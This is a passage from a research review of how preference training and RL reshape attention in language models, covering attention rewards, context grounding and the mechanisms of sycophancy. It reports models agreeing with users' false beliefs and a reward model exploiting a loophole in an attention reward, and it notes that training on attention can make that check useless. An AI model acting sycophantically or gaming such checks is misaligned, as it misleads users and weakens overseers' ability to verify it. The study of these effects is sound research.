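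The experiments used Qwen-2.5-VL-7B, a model that reads text, images and video. Training used about 51,000 questions with eight responses each. A program gave a reward for an exactly correct answer and another for the right format. The table shows scores on eight of the 15 benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Before training | GRPO | With the attention term |
|---|---|---|---|
| V* (details in images) | 70.7 | 68.6 | 73.3 |
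| ChartQA (charts) | 84.0 | 81.7 | 86.4 |
| VizWiz (everyday photographs) | 71.2 | 67.9 | 71.7 |
| MMMU-Pro (expert knowledge) | 36.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |
| LongVideoBench (long videos) | 57.0 | 57.9 | 60.1 |
| NExT-QA (events in videos) | 73.7 | 70.7 | 74.1 |
| LVBench (very long videos) | 40.5 | 43.9 | 44.2 |
| VideoMMMU (learning from videos) | 47.6 | 49.7 | 48.6 |

Training with the attention term beat GRPO on every benchmark except VideoMMMU. The term helped more when images were shown in finer detail. On V*, its lead grew from 1.6 points with 512 tokens per image to 6.3 points with 2,048. However, GRPO left the model worse than before training on eight of the 15 benchmarks, and much of the attention term's lead comes from avoiding that damage. On VizWiz, the model trained with the term scored 3.8 points above GRPO but only 0.5 above the starting model. We would expect these results if the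 term worked by limiting how far training moved the model from its starting point. A comparison with a stronger KL penalty or fewer updates would help to test this explanation, but the main baselines were GRPO and another video-trained model.

A second version can shift a model's attention to new places. A student model writes the responses, and training makes its attention more like that of a larger teacher with 32 billion parameters, regardless of the reward. The student scored 75.3 on NExT-QA and 72.3 on V*, compared with 70.9 and 68.1 when training distilled only the teacher's token probabilities.

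These results don't show how human preferences affect attention, because the reward was a rule applied to questions with known answers. The accuracies also don't show which heads changed, and averaging over heads can hide changes. If one head attends to the question and another to the image, and training makes them swap roles, the average stays the same.

### Scoring the policy's internal signals

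*From Rewarding What Models Say to How They Think* (Han, Shan and colleagues, 2026) trains a separate network to score the policy's internal signals. This 46-million-parameter network, the Attention Process Reward Model, takes the final hidden vectors of a response and the average attention map of the last few layers. It groups the tokens into a smaller number of learned "concepts", builds a graph from the attention between them and turns the graph into one score.

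To train the network, Han and colleagues have the policy write several solutions to each mathematics problem and use a program to check the answers. One loss trains the network to score a correct solution at least 0.2 higher than an incorrect one. A second, smaller loss trains it to score the original attention map higher than a copy with dropped, reordered or noisy weights. During reinforcement learning, they take the difference between each response's score and its group's average, multiply it by a constant, and add the result to the response's advantage. They retrain the network periodically because the policy's attention drifts.

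With GRPO, the share of problems that the policy solved at least once in eight attempts rose from 52.6% to 56.0% for a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and from 61.7% to 65.1% for a 4-billion-parameter one. Average accuracy per attempt rose by only 1.4 and 0.2 points, respectively. These figures are averages over four benchmarks, one of which has only 30 problems. For both models, two more solved problems on that benchmark account for half of the gain in the share solved at least once.

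The score's dependence on attention also comes partly from how the network was trained. For the smaller model, shuffling the attention maps reduced the network's accuracy in telling correct from incorrect solutions from 78.6% to 62.5%. But a network trained without the second loss was 76.4% accurate, and shuffling reduced this only to 76.2%, so the network could do almost as well using the hidden vectors alone. The second loss had trained the full network to give shuffled maps low scores, which is what the shuffling test measured.

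Some evidence suggests that the score captures more than correctness. Among correct solutions, it correlated at 0.36 to 0.40 with another model's ratings of the reasoning. It explained about two percentage points of the variation in those ratings beyond what the problem, correctness and length explained.

### When a check becomes a target

Han and colleagues justify scoring attention with a proof that different attention patterns can produce the same output. For example, if three tokens have values of 0, 1 and 2, a head that attends only to the middle token outputs 1, and so does a head that attends equally to the other two. For long texts, such alternatives always exist. They conclude that a reward based only on text misses differences in how a model reached its answer. The proof also shows a risk in rewarding attention, because a model could adopt the rewarded pattern without changing what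 its heads output.

How easily this can happen depends on whether the gradient passes through the attention itself.

| Source | Whose attention | Use in training | Gradient passes through it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dou and colleagues | Reward model | Raise attention to relevant text | Yes |
| Zang | Reward model | Match a smaller model's maps | Yes |
| Chan and colleagues | Reward model | Divide the score | No |
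| *Reinforced Attention Learning* | Policy | Keep or leave earlier patterns | Yes |
| Han and colleagues | Policy | Score the patterns | No |

If the gradient passes through the reward, training can change the attention directly, whether or not the output improves. Otherwise, the reward is a fixed number for each sampled response, and the policy can only learn to write responses that score well. The policy can still exploit errors in the scorer, as with any reward model.

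Dou and colleagues observed a case of the first kind. When they rewarded only the average attention to the context, the reward model tended to put a large amount of attention on a few tokens that may have been useful only for the training data. They added the penalty for uneven attention to prevent this. Their formula has another loophole because it uses the scores before the softmax. Adding the same amount to every token's score would raise the average in the relevant segments without changing any attention weights.

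Suppose a developer rewards the policy for attending to "6-year-old" in the moon prompt. Before training, a large weight on those words is some evidence that the model uses them, although weights can mislead. After training, the weight will be large even if the head copies nothing useful from the words. The model may be better, but the developer can no longer use the weight to check whether it uses those words.

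Attention is more informative when training does not directly target it. *Perception-Aware Policy Optimization for Multimodal Reasoning* (2025) and *Are We Rewarding the Wrong Module?* (2026) changed other parts of training for models that read images, then compared the resulting attention maps with those from GRPO. In both papers, models trained with the new method attended more to the image and to its relevant regions. The comparisons use selected examples, but neither method's loss rewarded this change in attention.

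A developer who does train on attention can leave other checks out of training and use them for testing. Replacing "6-year-old" with "physicist" still tests whether the answer depends on the audience, and blocking attention to the words tests whether the heads' access to them matters. The best evidence for AttnRM comes from this kind of check. Its score for the diet reply fell when the user's question changed, and a higher attention weight alone could not have shown that the score depended on the question.

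## Does preference training make a model use the evidence in its prompt?

Preference training can make a model use the evidence in its prompt if the preferred responses in the training pairs follow that evidence. Suppose a passage describes the footballer Bobby Moore as American, and the user asks which country he was a citizen of. A model that has memorised that Moore was British could answer from the passage or from memory. Researchers call it context grounding when the model follows the passage and answers "the United States". They use false passages so that the passage and the model's memory give different answers, but the same ability lets a model use a true passage that is newer than its training data.

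### Training on pairs that favour the passage

In *Context-DPO*, Bi, Huang and colleagues (2024) built a test called ConFiQA from such conflicts. They took facts about well-known people and places, had GPT-4 write a passage containing each fact, and then replaced the true answer with a false one. Harder questions combine up to four facts. In one example, the passages describe Moore as American and Željko Komšić as president of the United States, and the question asks for the head of state of Moore's country.

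The training pairs have the same structure. The preferred response reasons from the passages to Komšić, and the rejected one reasons from the real facts to Charles III. The table shows how often each model followed the passage on single-fact questions:

| Model | Before training | Reworded prompt | SFT on preferred responses | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 61.5% | 77.3% | 63.2% | 92.3% |
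| Llama 3 8B | 35.8% | 32.7% | 36.9% | 69.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 39.3% | 60.3% | 39.4% | 78.6% |
| Qwen2 7B | 24.0% | 58.0% | 24.8% | 74.3% |

The reworded prompt attributes the passage to somebody called Bob and asks what the answer is in Bob's opinion. This helped three of the four models, but DPO helped all of them more.

Bi and colleagues report average improvements of 35% to 280% relative to the starting rates. The figure for Qwen2 is high mainly because its rate on the hardest questions rose from 10% to 55%. Scores on TruthfulQA, a test of factual accuracy without passages, changed by about two points at most, so the models had not simply lost their knowledge.

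### Nine recipes from one checkpoint

Gupta and Gupta compared nine training recipes, all starting from the instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5-1.5B. For their main test, they took 1,089 simple facts from CounterFact that the model could complete from memory and put a false statement before each one, as in "The Eiffel Tower is in Rome. The Eiffel Tower is in". The update rate is the share of responses that follow the false statement, out of those that give either the false or the true answer.

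| Recipe | Update rate |
|---|---|
| No further training | 55.8% |
| GRPO, reward for correct answers | 56.9% |
| GRPO, same reward, prompt that stresses the evidence | 59.5% |
| GRPO, added reward for citations | 56.3% |
| GRPO, added reward for answers that the passage makes more likely | 57.7% |
| GRPO, reward for the passage's false answer | 56.6% |
| SFT without conflicts | 58.3% |
| SFT on a mixture of conflicting, ordinary and irrelevant passages | 60.2% |
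| SFT mostly on conflicts | 62.0% |
| DPO on ConFiQA pairs | 64.6% |

SFT on mostly conflicting examples gained an average of 6.3 points, and DPO gained 9.2, over four runs each. SFT without conflicting examples also helped a little, so the conflicting examples account for about 4.4 points of the SFT gain. The first two GRPO recipes gained 0.6 and 1.7 points, and both confidence intervals included zero.

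DPO did far better on ConFiQA, the source of its training pairs. It raised the update rate from 36–59% to 94–98% in five models from three families. Little of this gain carried over to other tests. The 1.5-billion-parameter model gained 38 points on ConFiQA but only three on FaithEval, a multiple-choice test with false passages. The SFT mixture, trained on other data, reached 90% on ConFiQA, although that figure is based on only 52 questions. DPO also trained on 4,500 pairs for three passes, against 1,500 examples and two passes for SFT, so its lead may come as much from the data as from the loss. On ordinary questions about several passages, DPO hardly changed the score of the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, but it lowered the score of the 3-billion-parameter one by 3 points and that of Llama 3.2 3B by 9.5 points.

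GRPO did raise the score it rewarded, for correct answers on its training task, from 44 to 56. But the passages in that task were true, so a model could get the reward by answering from memory or from the text. That ambiguity can't explain why the fifth GRPO recipe also failed, because that recipe directly rewarded the passage's false answer, though Gupta and Gupta ran it only once.

Another possible reason is that GRPO had too few differences in reward to learn from. On 61% of the training prompts, all eight responses received the same reward, which gives GRPO no signal. Gupta and Gupta tried to fix this with a short round of SFT before GRPO. The share of prompts on which at least one response gave the passage's answer rose from 38% to 45%, but the share without a signal stayed at about 62%, and GRPO then added only 0.1 points. Because SFT didn't reduce the share of prompts without a signal,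 the explanation remains untested.

### Stronger parts or new ones?

Training could improve grounding by strengthening parts the model already has or by building new ones. Prakash and colleagues had earlier found strengthening in a study that did not involve preference training. A Llama model read sentences such as "The apple is in Box F" and then had to complete "Box F contains the". Fine-tuning on arithmetic raised its accuracy from 66% to 82%. In the original model, some attention heads identify the position of the right object, others pass this position on, and a last group attends to the object and copies it. Each group kept its function after fine-tuning, and the tuned models also used additional heads that performed the same functions. Inserting the last group's outputs from a tuned model into the original raised the original's accuracy to that of the tuned model.

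Gupta and Gupta looked for the attention heads that matter most when a passage conflicts with the model's memory by removing each of its 336 heads in turn. They repeated the search in six of the trained versions. Seven or eight of the top eight heads were the same as before training, whereas two random sets of eight would share 0.2 heads on average.

Removing these heads hardly affected recall from memory, and none of them were among the top eight heads for recall, so they do not simply matter for every task.

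The overlap in heads shows that training left the important ones in place, but not that it strengthened them or that the gains depend on them. The GRPO versions also kept all eight, although their grounding had hardly improved. A model could also keep the same heads and improve through something new elsewhere.

### Adding and subtracting a direction

To test what the gains depend on, Gupta and Gupta used a direction in the residual stream. They took the starting model's vector at the last token, in layer 21 of 28, and averaged it over cases where the model followed the passage. From this they subtracted the average over cases where it followed its memory. They then added the resulting direction to the starting model and subtracted it from trained ones, with random directions of the same length as controls. The table shows the share of ConFiQA questions on which the model gave only the passage's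 answer, counting every question that the model could answer from memory:

| Model | Change | Measured direction | Random direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | Added | 56.9% | 46.0% |
| After DPO | Subtracted | 42.5% | 70.1% |
| After SFT mostly on conflicts | Subtracted | 26.7% | 67.2% |

On the same 137 questions, the starting model followed the passage 64 times, the starting model with the direction added 78 times, and the DPO model 104 times. Adding the direction recovered 14 of DPO's 40 extra answers, or 35%. The model still followed the passage on every question where it had done so without the direction. Adding the direction more strongly recovered 40%, but changed the model's token probabilities by more than the limit Gupta and Gupta adopted.

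This supports the view that training strengthens an existing ability, because the direction existed before any of the nine recipes began. It already influenced the choice between passage and memory, and pushing the model along it reproduced part of what DPO achieves. When Gupta and Gupta measured the direction again in four trained versions, it was nearly parallel to the original, with cosines of 0.92 to 0.98, where 1 means identical. During DPO, the update rate on ConFiQA rose from 58% to 93% in the first fifth of training, while the direction hardly turned. Rewording the prompt as Bi and colleagues did also raised the starting model's count, to 76, so much of the ability was available without training.

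The subtraction results are weaker evidence than they seem. Subtracting the direction lowered the SFT model to 26.7%, far below the starting model's 46.7%, although the two sets of questions differ slightly. It therefore removed grounding that the model had before training as well as the gain from training. Subtraction would have disrupted a new mechanism just as much if that mechanism acted through the same direction. The intervention also left 41% of the DPO model's responses without a choice between the two answers, compared with 27% with a random direction.

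The other 65% of DPO's gain is unexplained. Training may have strengthened the same parts in ways that one vector at one layer can't reproduce, or it may have added something that the tests missed. Gupta and Gupta found a second, almost perpendicular direction that also affects grounding, so the first is not the whole mechanism. They did not swap attention patterns, so it isn't clear whether the heads give the passage more weight after training or copy different information from it.

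"Existing" here means present in the starting checkpoint, which had already been through instruction tuning. That tuning may have created the heads' role.

### Rewarding the use of evidence

Other studies show that reinforcement learning can improve grounding when the task and reward suit it. In *Teaching Large Language Models to Maintain Contextual Faithfulness*, Si, Zhao and colleagues (2025) used GRPO to train a model on 10,000 synthetic questions, including some with false passages, some with irrelevant text and some that required several steps of reasoning. The model wrote a long answer and a short one. A program checked the short answer, then replaced the passage with the long answer to see whether the model could still reach the right conclusion. Without this second check, the model copied fragments of the passage even when the task called for full sentences.

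They also ran SFT and Context-DPO for comparison. The results for Llama 3 8B were:

| Training | ConFiQA | FaithEval |
|---|---|---|
| None | 58.2% | 52.0% |
| SFT on the synthetic questions | 70.3% | 43.0% |
| Context-DPO | 72.9% | 37.5% |
| GRPO with the new rewards | 80.9% | 74.6% |

These results conflict with those of other studies. SFT raised the ConFiQA score by 12 points, whereas Bi and colleagues found that it hardly helped. They concluded that SFT doesn't teach a model to follow passages in general, but the difference may come from their training data or settings. Context-DPO lowered the FaithEval score, while Gupta and Gupta saw gains of three to five points from DPO on similar pairs. Gupta and Gupta's update rate leaves out responses that give neither the passage's answer nor the remembered one, whereas Si and colleagues count them as errors. A model that often gave such responses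 could look better on the first measure and worse on the second.

The results conflict most on GRPO. Training on false passages explains only part of the gain that Si and colleagues found. Average accuracy on their short-answer tests rose from 51.9% to 73.1% with false passages in the training data, and to 67.8% when they replaced those passages with true ones. Their models were about five times as large as the one in the nine-recipe comparison and were trained on more varied questions, and no experiment has separated the effects of these differences.

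Long documents create a further obstacle. Chen, Shieh and Bing (2026), in *LongRLVR*, had a model list the relevant sections of a document before answering. They prove that, if the reward depends only on the answer, the gradient for selecting a needed section is at most

p(1 − p) × largest gain from the section × probability that the sections it depends on are already selected

where p is the model's probability of selecting it. Suppose an answer earns a reward of 1 only if the model selects all four needed sections, and it selects each independently with a probability of 0.2. The first factor is 0.16 and the last is 0.2³, or 0.008, so the gradient is about 0.0013. A separate reward of 1 for each correct section would add 0.16, which is 125 times as much.

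Chen and colleagues added a reward for naming the relevant sections of a text in the response, with a penalty for naming irrelevant ones. On a test of questions about long texts, a 14-billion-parameter model scored 75.2 before training, 73.2 after training on answers alone and 88.9 with the added reward. When only the choice of sections was rewarded, performance on another test rose at first but later declined. The reward encourages the model to read the sections it names, but doesn't specify any attention pattern.

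A reward for explanations that agree with the evidence is harder to interpret. In *EvidenceRL*, Tamo, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained models to diagnose heart patients, with a reward that gave the most weight to whether the patient's records supported the stated reasoning, as judged by a separate model. For a 3-billion-parameter model, the share of diagnoses that were both correct and supported rose from 31.8% to 61.6%. However, the support score in the test came from the same kind of automatic check as the reward. The score also can't show that the model used the records to reach its diagnosis, since a model can choose an answer from memory and then find support for it. A more direct test would be to change a record and check whether the diagnosis changes.

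### Ordinary training data

The pairs in Context-DPO were built to favour the passage, so its results don't show what general human preferences do. Studies of ordinary instruction data suggest that the effect depends on how often the training examples require the context. *Context-Parametric Inversion* (Goyal, Baek and colleagues, 2025) found that reliance on the context first rises during SFT and then falls, even as scores on standard tests keep improving. The paper attributes the fall to examples in which the passage repeats what the model already knows. Early in training, examples that require the passage have a high loss, and learning from them shifts the model's attention towards the passage. Later, the model can reduce its loss further by answering the other examples from memory, and its attention moves away from the passage. False passages in the training data helped only on similar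 tasks. *Instruction Tuning with and without Context* (Lee, Yoon and colleagues) likewise found that models trained with passages in their examples relied more on the given text and less on memory.

The format of a conversation can also reduce attention to the passage. Wang, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *On the loss of context-awareness in general instruction fine-tuning*, asked models to find a sentence in a long, irrelevant text. Most tuned models did worse than their base versions, but much of the loss disappeared without the markers that separate the user's turn from the assistant's. With the markers, the attention heads they examined gave less weight to the user's text. Raising that weight by hand improved the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model's score from 92.1% to 93.8%, compared with 95.8% without markers, but slightly reduced accuracy on questions that also required arithmetic.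 The shift in attention therefore seems to explain part of the loss. The Llama 2 chat models had received both supervised fine-tuning and RLHF, so comparing them with their base versions can't separate the effects of the two.

In *Emergence of Context Characteristics Sensitivity in Large Language Models*, Wangsajaya, Yu and Augenstein (2026) measured which properties of a passage predicted whether a model would use it as the model went through SFT, DPO and RLVR on general-purpose data. During SFT, models became more inclined to follow passages that were short, fluent and worded like the question. DPO largely reversed this in a 1-billion-parameter Llama model but strengthened the preference for similar wording in an 8-billion-parameter one. Preferred and rejected responses differed more in this respect in the larger model's DPO data, which may explain the contrast, but so may the difference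 in model size. RLVR mostly kept the direction of DPO's effects.

In the smaller model, accuracy on two tests with false passages stayed at roughly 80% to 90% throughout SFT and DPO. General preference data changed which passages the model was likely to follow but had little effect on how often it followed them overall.

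## Does preference training make a model follow the user's opinions?

Preference training makes a model agree with users more often if the reward model scores agreement above correction. But most base models already follow users' suggestions, using attention heads that formed during pretraining. The most direct evidence that attention changes after pretraining comes from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which uses a program to check answers instead of human feedback.

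### The behavioural evidence

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) argued in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* that human feedback can encourage sycophancy. They tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta on free-form writing tasks. The assistants admitted mistakes they had not made, gave biased feedback and repeated users' errors. In Anthropic's published preference data, people were more likely to choose a response that matched the user's views. Both people and reward models sometimes preferred a well-written sycophantic answer to a correct one.

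This showed that the data contained a preference for agreement, but finished assistants have been through several stages of training, so their behaviour can't show which stage was responsible. The finding also left open when such a preference is strong enough to change a model.

### When optimisation amplifies agreement

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derive the condition from the closed-form optimum of RLHF. Take a prompt in which the user states a false belief, and let q be the probability that the reference model agrees. The optimum multiplies the probability of each response by exp(r/β), where β is the weight of the KL penalty. Let w_A be the average of this multiplier over agreeing responses and w_C its average over correcting ones. After training, the probability of agreement is q w_A / Z, where Z = q w_A + (1 − q) w_C. Subtracting q gives

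change in agreement = q(1 − q)(w_A − w_C) / Z

Agreement therefore increases exactly when w_A is larger than w_C. Suppose a user believes that Sydney is the capital of Australia, and the model has three possible replies with these invented rewards:

| Reply | Reward | Reference model | β = 10 | β = 1 | β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrects the user | 1 | 80% | 80.3% | 65.3% | 22.5% |
| Agrees curtly | 0 | 15% | 13.6% | 4.5% | 0.6% |
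| Agrees warmly and persuasively | 3 | 5% | 6.1% | 30.2% | 76.9% |
| Total agreement | | 20% | 19.7% | 34.7% | 77.5% |

The average reward is 0.75 for agreement and 1 for correction. Under a strong KL penalty, only these averages matter, and agreement falls slightly. As the penalty weakens, the exponential gives more weight to the highest reward, so one rare but very highly rated agreeing reply can make agreement rise instead. A developer who compared only average rewards would miss this increase.

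Because of the factor q(1 − q), a model that is confident about the facts changes less. If the reference model agreed only 1% of the time, with the same mix of curt and warm replies, agreement would rise to 2.1% at β = 1 but to 12% at β = 0.5, so confidence limits the change less as the penalty weakens.

The rewards come from people's comparisons of replies. Under the Bradley-Terry model, agreeing replies get a higher average reward than correcting ones if the average log-odds that people prefer the agreeing reply are positive. This average can be negative even when agreement wins most comparisons. If nine in ten agreeing replies beat the correction 60% of the time and the tenth wins only 1% of the time, agreement wins 54% of comparisons, but the average log-odds are −0.09 because the tenth reply loses so heavily. Shapira and colleagues suspect that the bias towards agreement is strongest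 when the person who wrote the prompt also labels the replies, since people who hold a false belief may prefer to see it confirmed.

One experiment tested how often real reward models favour agreement, using factual questions that included a false suggestion from the user. For each question, a model wrote 64 replies agreeing with the suggestion and 64 correcting it. Public reward models gave the correcting replies a higher average score on most prompts, but favoured agreement on about 30% to 40%. The model was told which side to take, so its replies may differ from what a policy would write without that instruction.

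The reward model's scores predicted how optimisation would change sycophancy. Shapira and colleagues sampled several replies from an SFT model and kept the one with the highest reward. Sycophancy rose with the number of samples on prompts where the reward model favoured agreement, and fell on the other prompts. A PPO-trained version of the model was also more sycophantic than the SFT version.

They propose subtracting a penalty from the reward for replies that agree with the user when the user is wrong. The smallest penalty that stops agreement from rising on a prompt is β log(w_A / w_C), or 0.75 in the example at β = 1. They prove that this penalty changes the RLHF optimum as little as possible, but they did not train a model with it. A developer would also need to reliably detect when a reply agrees with the user and when the user is wrong.

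### Opinion heads and answer heads

The reward explains why a model might agree more with the user, but not how the user's opinion influences the answer. In *Tracing Mechanisms of Sycophantic Agreement in Language Models*, Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026) traced this influence in three instruction-tuned models, using science questions that the models answered correctly until the user named a wrong option.

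The experiment compared three versions of each question. The first had no opinion, and the second added one, such as "I believe the answer is (B)". The third had no opinion but swapped the labels of two options so that the correct answer was labeled (B). The model answers (B) in both the second and third versions, but only the second includes an opinion.

Chen and colleagues then patched the residual stream at the last token, inserting values from the first version into each of the others. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, patching the version with swapped labels had almost no effect before layer 17, where the original answer suddenly returned, so the model selects an option at about that layer. In the version with an opinion, patching began to restore the correct answer at around layer 12, so the opinion had reached the last token several layers before the model selected an answer.

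Patching heads one at a time revealed two groups. Heads in layer 17 and beyond mattered whether or not the question came with an opinion, so they retrieve an answer in either case. A few earlier heads mattered only when there was an opinion. On questions chosen because the model had followed the opinion, patching the four most important of these "opinion heads" together reduced sycophantic answers from 100% to 13.5%. In Mistral and Gemma models, more heads shared this role.

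The opinion heads' output seems to work like a pointer to whichever option the user prefers, which later heads can follow only in the original prompt. The heads don't simply copy an option's letter. Eight of the ten strongest were the same when the questions had free-form answers, and eight were the same when the user described the answer without naming it, for instance calling hydrogen "the lightest and most abundant element". They also don't seem to carry the answer itself. Chen and colleagues moved a head's output into an unrelated question and measured how much more likely the first question's wrong answer became. Opinion heads had about a fifth of the effect of answer heads.

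When a user asks "Are you sure?" without naming another answer, the mechanism is partly different. Only four of the top ten heads were the same as when the user names one, and several of the others carried the model's original, correct answer. Chen and colleagues conclude that these heads suppress it. Training may therefore change sycophancy in one situation but not in another, depending on which heads it affects.

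They repeated the analysis on the base model of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to find out what post-training adds. Seven of the ten strongest early heads and nine of the ten strongest late heads were the same in both models. The tuned model's ten strongest early heads had an average effect of 0.116, compared with 0.051 for the same heads in the base model, while the late heads hardly differed (0.118 and 0.117). But choosing heads for their strength in the tuned model exaggerates the difference. Across all early heads, effects grew by about a third with post-training.

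Post-training thus appears to strengthen the part of the model that carries opinions without changing how it retrieves answers. The comparison covers everything Meta did after pretraining, so it doesn't isolate the effect of preference training. Patching a head's output also doesn't show whether the head attends more to the opinion or copies more from it.

### Persuasion changes where heads look

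In *How LLMs Are Persuaded*, Sun, Kong and colleagues (2026) separated attention from copying, although they compared prompts rather than stages of training. They placed a misleading argument before a multiple-choice question and looked for the attention heads that made the model switch to the wrong option. In each of four model families, one or a few heads in the middle layers accounted for most of the effect. In a Llama 3 model, the strongest was head 24 in layer 17, the depth at which Chen and colleagues found that a related model's answer is determined.

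This head's output to the residual stream forms four clusters, one for each option. A successful argument moves the output from the correct option's cluster to another, and few outputs fall in between. The head's value and output matrices pass on the identity of whichever option it attends to. When Sun and colleagues replaced only the heads' attention patterns with those from the prompt without the argument, the probability of the correct answer rose by 42.1 percentage points. Replacing the heads' whole output in the same way raised it by 47.3 points, so redirected attention accounted for about nine tenths of the effect.

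The redirection starts in shallower layers, where heads attend to keywords in the argument and change the representations of the answer options. The change lies mainly along one direction. The later head's key matrix reads this direction, and the option with the largest value along it gets the most attention. Sun and colleagues could steer the model towards any of the four options by changing this value by hand.

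Persuasion can therefore change an answer by redirecting the model's attention, without changing its weights. This does not show whether training changes the same process.

### Base models already follow hints

Gupta and colleagues tracked this behaviour through successive stages of training. They gave the model hints that pointed to a wrong option without real evidence. Each hint was a user's opinion, an earlier answer falsely attributed to the model, an irrelevant fact about the option, or an example that paired the same question with the wrong answer.

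The four kinds of hint change answers largely through the same attention heads. In three instruction-tuned models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, patching eight heads reversed 69% to 92% of the answers that hints had changed, while patching random sets of eight reversed at most 8%. When one kind of hint was left out of choosing the heads, patching them still reversed 60% to 98% of the changes that hint caused in the two models tested. The heads mattered much less when answers were free-form instead of multiple choice. Patching Gemma-2-2b's heads then reversed only 15.6% of the changes, and patching Llama's did little better than patching random heads.

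Most base models follow hints too. The table shows how often a hint changed a correct answer to the wrong option it named, when the base and tuned versions read the same plain text:

| Model | Base | Tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 70% | 62% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 71% | 25% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 75% | 58% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 51% | 19% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 25% | 8% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 33% | 43% |

Post-training as a whole clearly reduced the effect in four of the six models. It increased the effect only in OLMo 2, and that increase was no longer statistically significant when Gupta and colleagues scored the models' generated text instead of the probabilities of the option letters.

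Base models rarely answer correctly in chat format. A little training makes the format usable but also makes the models more likely to follow hints. Gupta and colleagues fine-tuned the Llama 3.1 8B base on about 200 ordinary assistant examples that contained no hints. On questions where Meta's chat model had followed the hint, the share of answers that did so rose from about a fifth to between 86% and 94%. The full SFT model, trained on 939,000 examples, followed 80% of the hints. The briefly trained models also answered fewer questions correctly without a hint. But on questions chosen without regard to any model's answers, hints raised the probability of the wrong option by 47 points in both the briefly trained models and the full SFT model.

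Even 200 examples of code had nearly the same effect on how often the model followed hints. Changing the residual stream without any training did too. Gupta and colleagues averaged the difference between the SFT and base models' residual streams at one early layer and added it to the base model's. On 120 test items not used to calculate this average, the modified base model followed 87% of hints, compared with 78% for the SFT model. However, 45 of these items shared a question with an item used in the calculation.

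In another experiment, eight ordinary exchanges preceded the question. Hints changed 46% of the base model's correct answers when these exchanges were formatted as chat turns, and none when the same text appeared without chat roles. The model seems to follow hints in chat format because it has begun to act as an assistant, even if no example has rewarded agreement. These experiments used SFT or no further training, so the behaviour doesn't require a preference for agreement.

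### From DPO to the final checkpoint

Later training can still make hints more or less effective. Gupta and colleagues studied two open pipelines, OLMo 2 and Tulu 3, which both apply SFT, DPO and then RLVR. Tulu 3 starts from Meta's Llama 3.1 base models. The table shows how much RLVR increased the effect of a hint, measured as the percentage-point rise in the probability of the hinted option. It covers only questions that the checkpoints before and after RLVR both answered correctly without a hint.

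| Model | User opinions of varying strength | Four original kinds of hint | Two new kinds of hint | Arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 8B | 7.5 | 5.0 | 7.1 | 4.5 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 7.4 | 5.3 | 3.6 | 11.6 |
| OLMo 2 13B | 1.5 | 0.9 | – | – |
| OLMo 2 32B | 3.1 | 3.6 | – | – |
| Tulu 3 70B | −0.1 | – | – | – |

The effect grew in 12 of the 13 tests, and 11 of the increases remained significant after correction for the number of tests. The 70-billion-parameter model showed no change, but this is weak evidence about large models because the relative change in its weights during RLVR was 45 times smaller than in the 8-billion-parameter model.

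These increases are not a direct result of human feedback. A program that checks answers does not reward agreement itself, and a model gets no reward for following a wrong hint if the program rewards only correct answers. The increases look like a side effect, although the experiments don't identify the cause. Lower confidence does not explain them, because the models did not become reliably less confident in the answers they gave without a hint.

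These experiments come closest to isolating a preference stage when they compare the SFT and DPO versions of Zephyr, a model without a reinforcement learning stage. DPO increased the effect of hints by 4.9 points, but with only 100 questions the result was not statistically significant. The training recipe may matter more than the choice of method. Meta's chat model, which starts from the same base as Tulu 3 8B, was 15 to 16 points less affected by hints than Tulu's final checkpoint.

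### Swapping attention between the checkpoints

To test whether attention caused the increase, Gupta and colleagues ran the DPO and final checkpoints with each other's attention patterns in six middle layers (10 to 15 in Tulu 3 8B and 12 to 17 in OLMo 2 7B). These layers are just below the first heads that tend to attend to the hinted option's letter. The swap moved each Tulu checkpoint's response to users' opinions 72% to 73% of the way to the other checkpoint's level, and each OLMo checkpoint's response 61% to 62% of the way.

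A change in where heads attend can therefore produce much of the increase in these two models. The layers also fit the findings of Chen and colleagues, who saw opinions reach the last position from about layer 12 in a model built on the same base as Tulu 3 8B. However, the two studies used different methods. The swap also replaced the patterns of every head in these layers, so it does not show that opinion heads were responsible.

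In Tulu, two random sets of layers, used as controls, moved 63% to 74% of the difference, as much as the chosen layers. Both included layer 17, which contains the head with the largest effect on answers. Swapping that layer alone moved 64% to 68%, and swapping it together with the six middle layers moved 88% to 89%. Gupta and colleagues then drew 20 new random sets for each model that excluded all the layers they had linked to hints. None moved as much as 30% in either direction. This makes it unlikely that swapping just any layers would have the same effect, but they measured the role of layer 17 on the same questions where they had noticed it.

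They also list 13 criteria, set before the relevant tests, that the results did not meet. These bear most directly on attention:

| Criterion | Result |
|---|---|
| The middle layers move more than twice as much as the strongest control | Not met in Tulu, because of layer 17 |
| For new kinds of hint, both controls move less than 30% | One control in Tulu moved 47% |
| Matching the checkpoints' attention to the hinted letter moves at least 60% in all four comparisons | One comparison gave 51% |
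| Adjusting only the heads that attend to the hinted letter moves at least 60% | 36% to 37% in OLMo, nothing in Tulu |
| Swapping only the values moves less than 30% | 33% to 38% in Tulu |
| In base models, the effect of hints rises with every increase in the middle layers' attention to them | In OLMo, it fell slightly at the last increase |

The first two failures weaken the claim that the six middle layers are special in Tulu. The next two show that the behaviour depends on more than the heads that attend to the hinted letter. The result for values means some of the change in Tulu can also come from what heads copy. Gupta and colleagues recorded the criteria in their own log, without outside timestamps, and did not specify in advance most of the 13 comparisons between the DPO and final checkpoints.

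Swapping only the queries moved 54% to 57% of the difference in OLMo, while swapping only the keys or only the values moved less than 30%. In Tulu, the queries moved 46% to 50%, and the keys and values each moved a substantial share. Adding one fixed vector to the queries in each of Tulu's middle layers had about the same effect as swapping the queries, so much of the change may be a shift in what these heads attend to that is the same for every prompt. In OLMo, the fixed vector reproduced less than half of the effect of swapping the queries.

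This differs from persuasion, which Sun and colleagues traced mainly to the attention keys. The two findings are compatible, because a persuasive text can change the keys so that a head attends more to one option, while training changes the head's queries.

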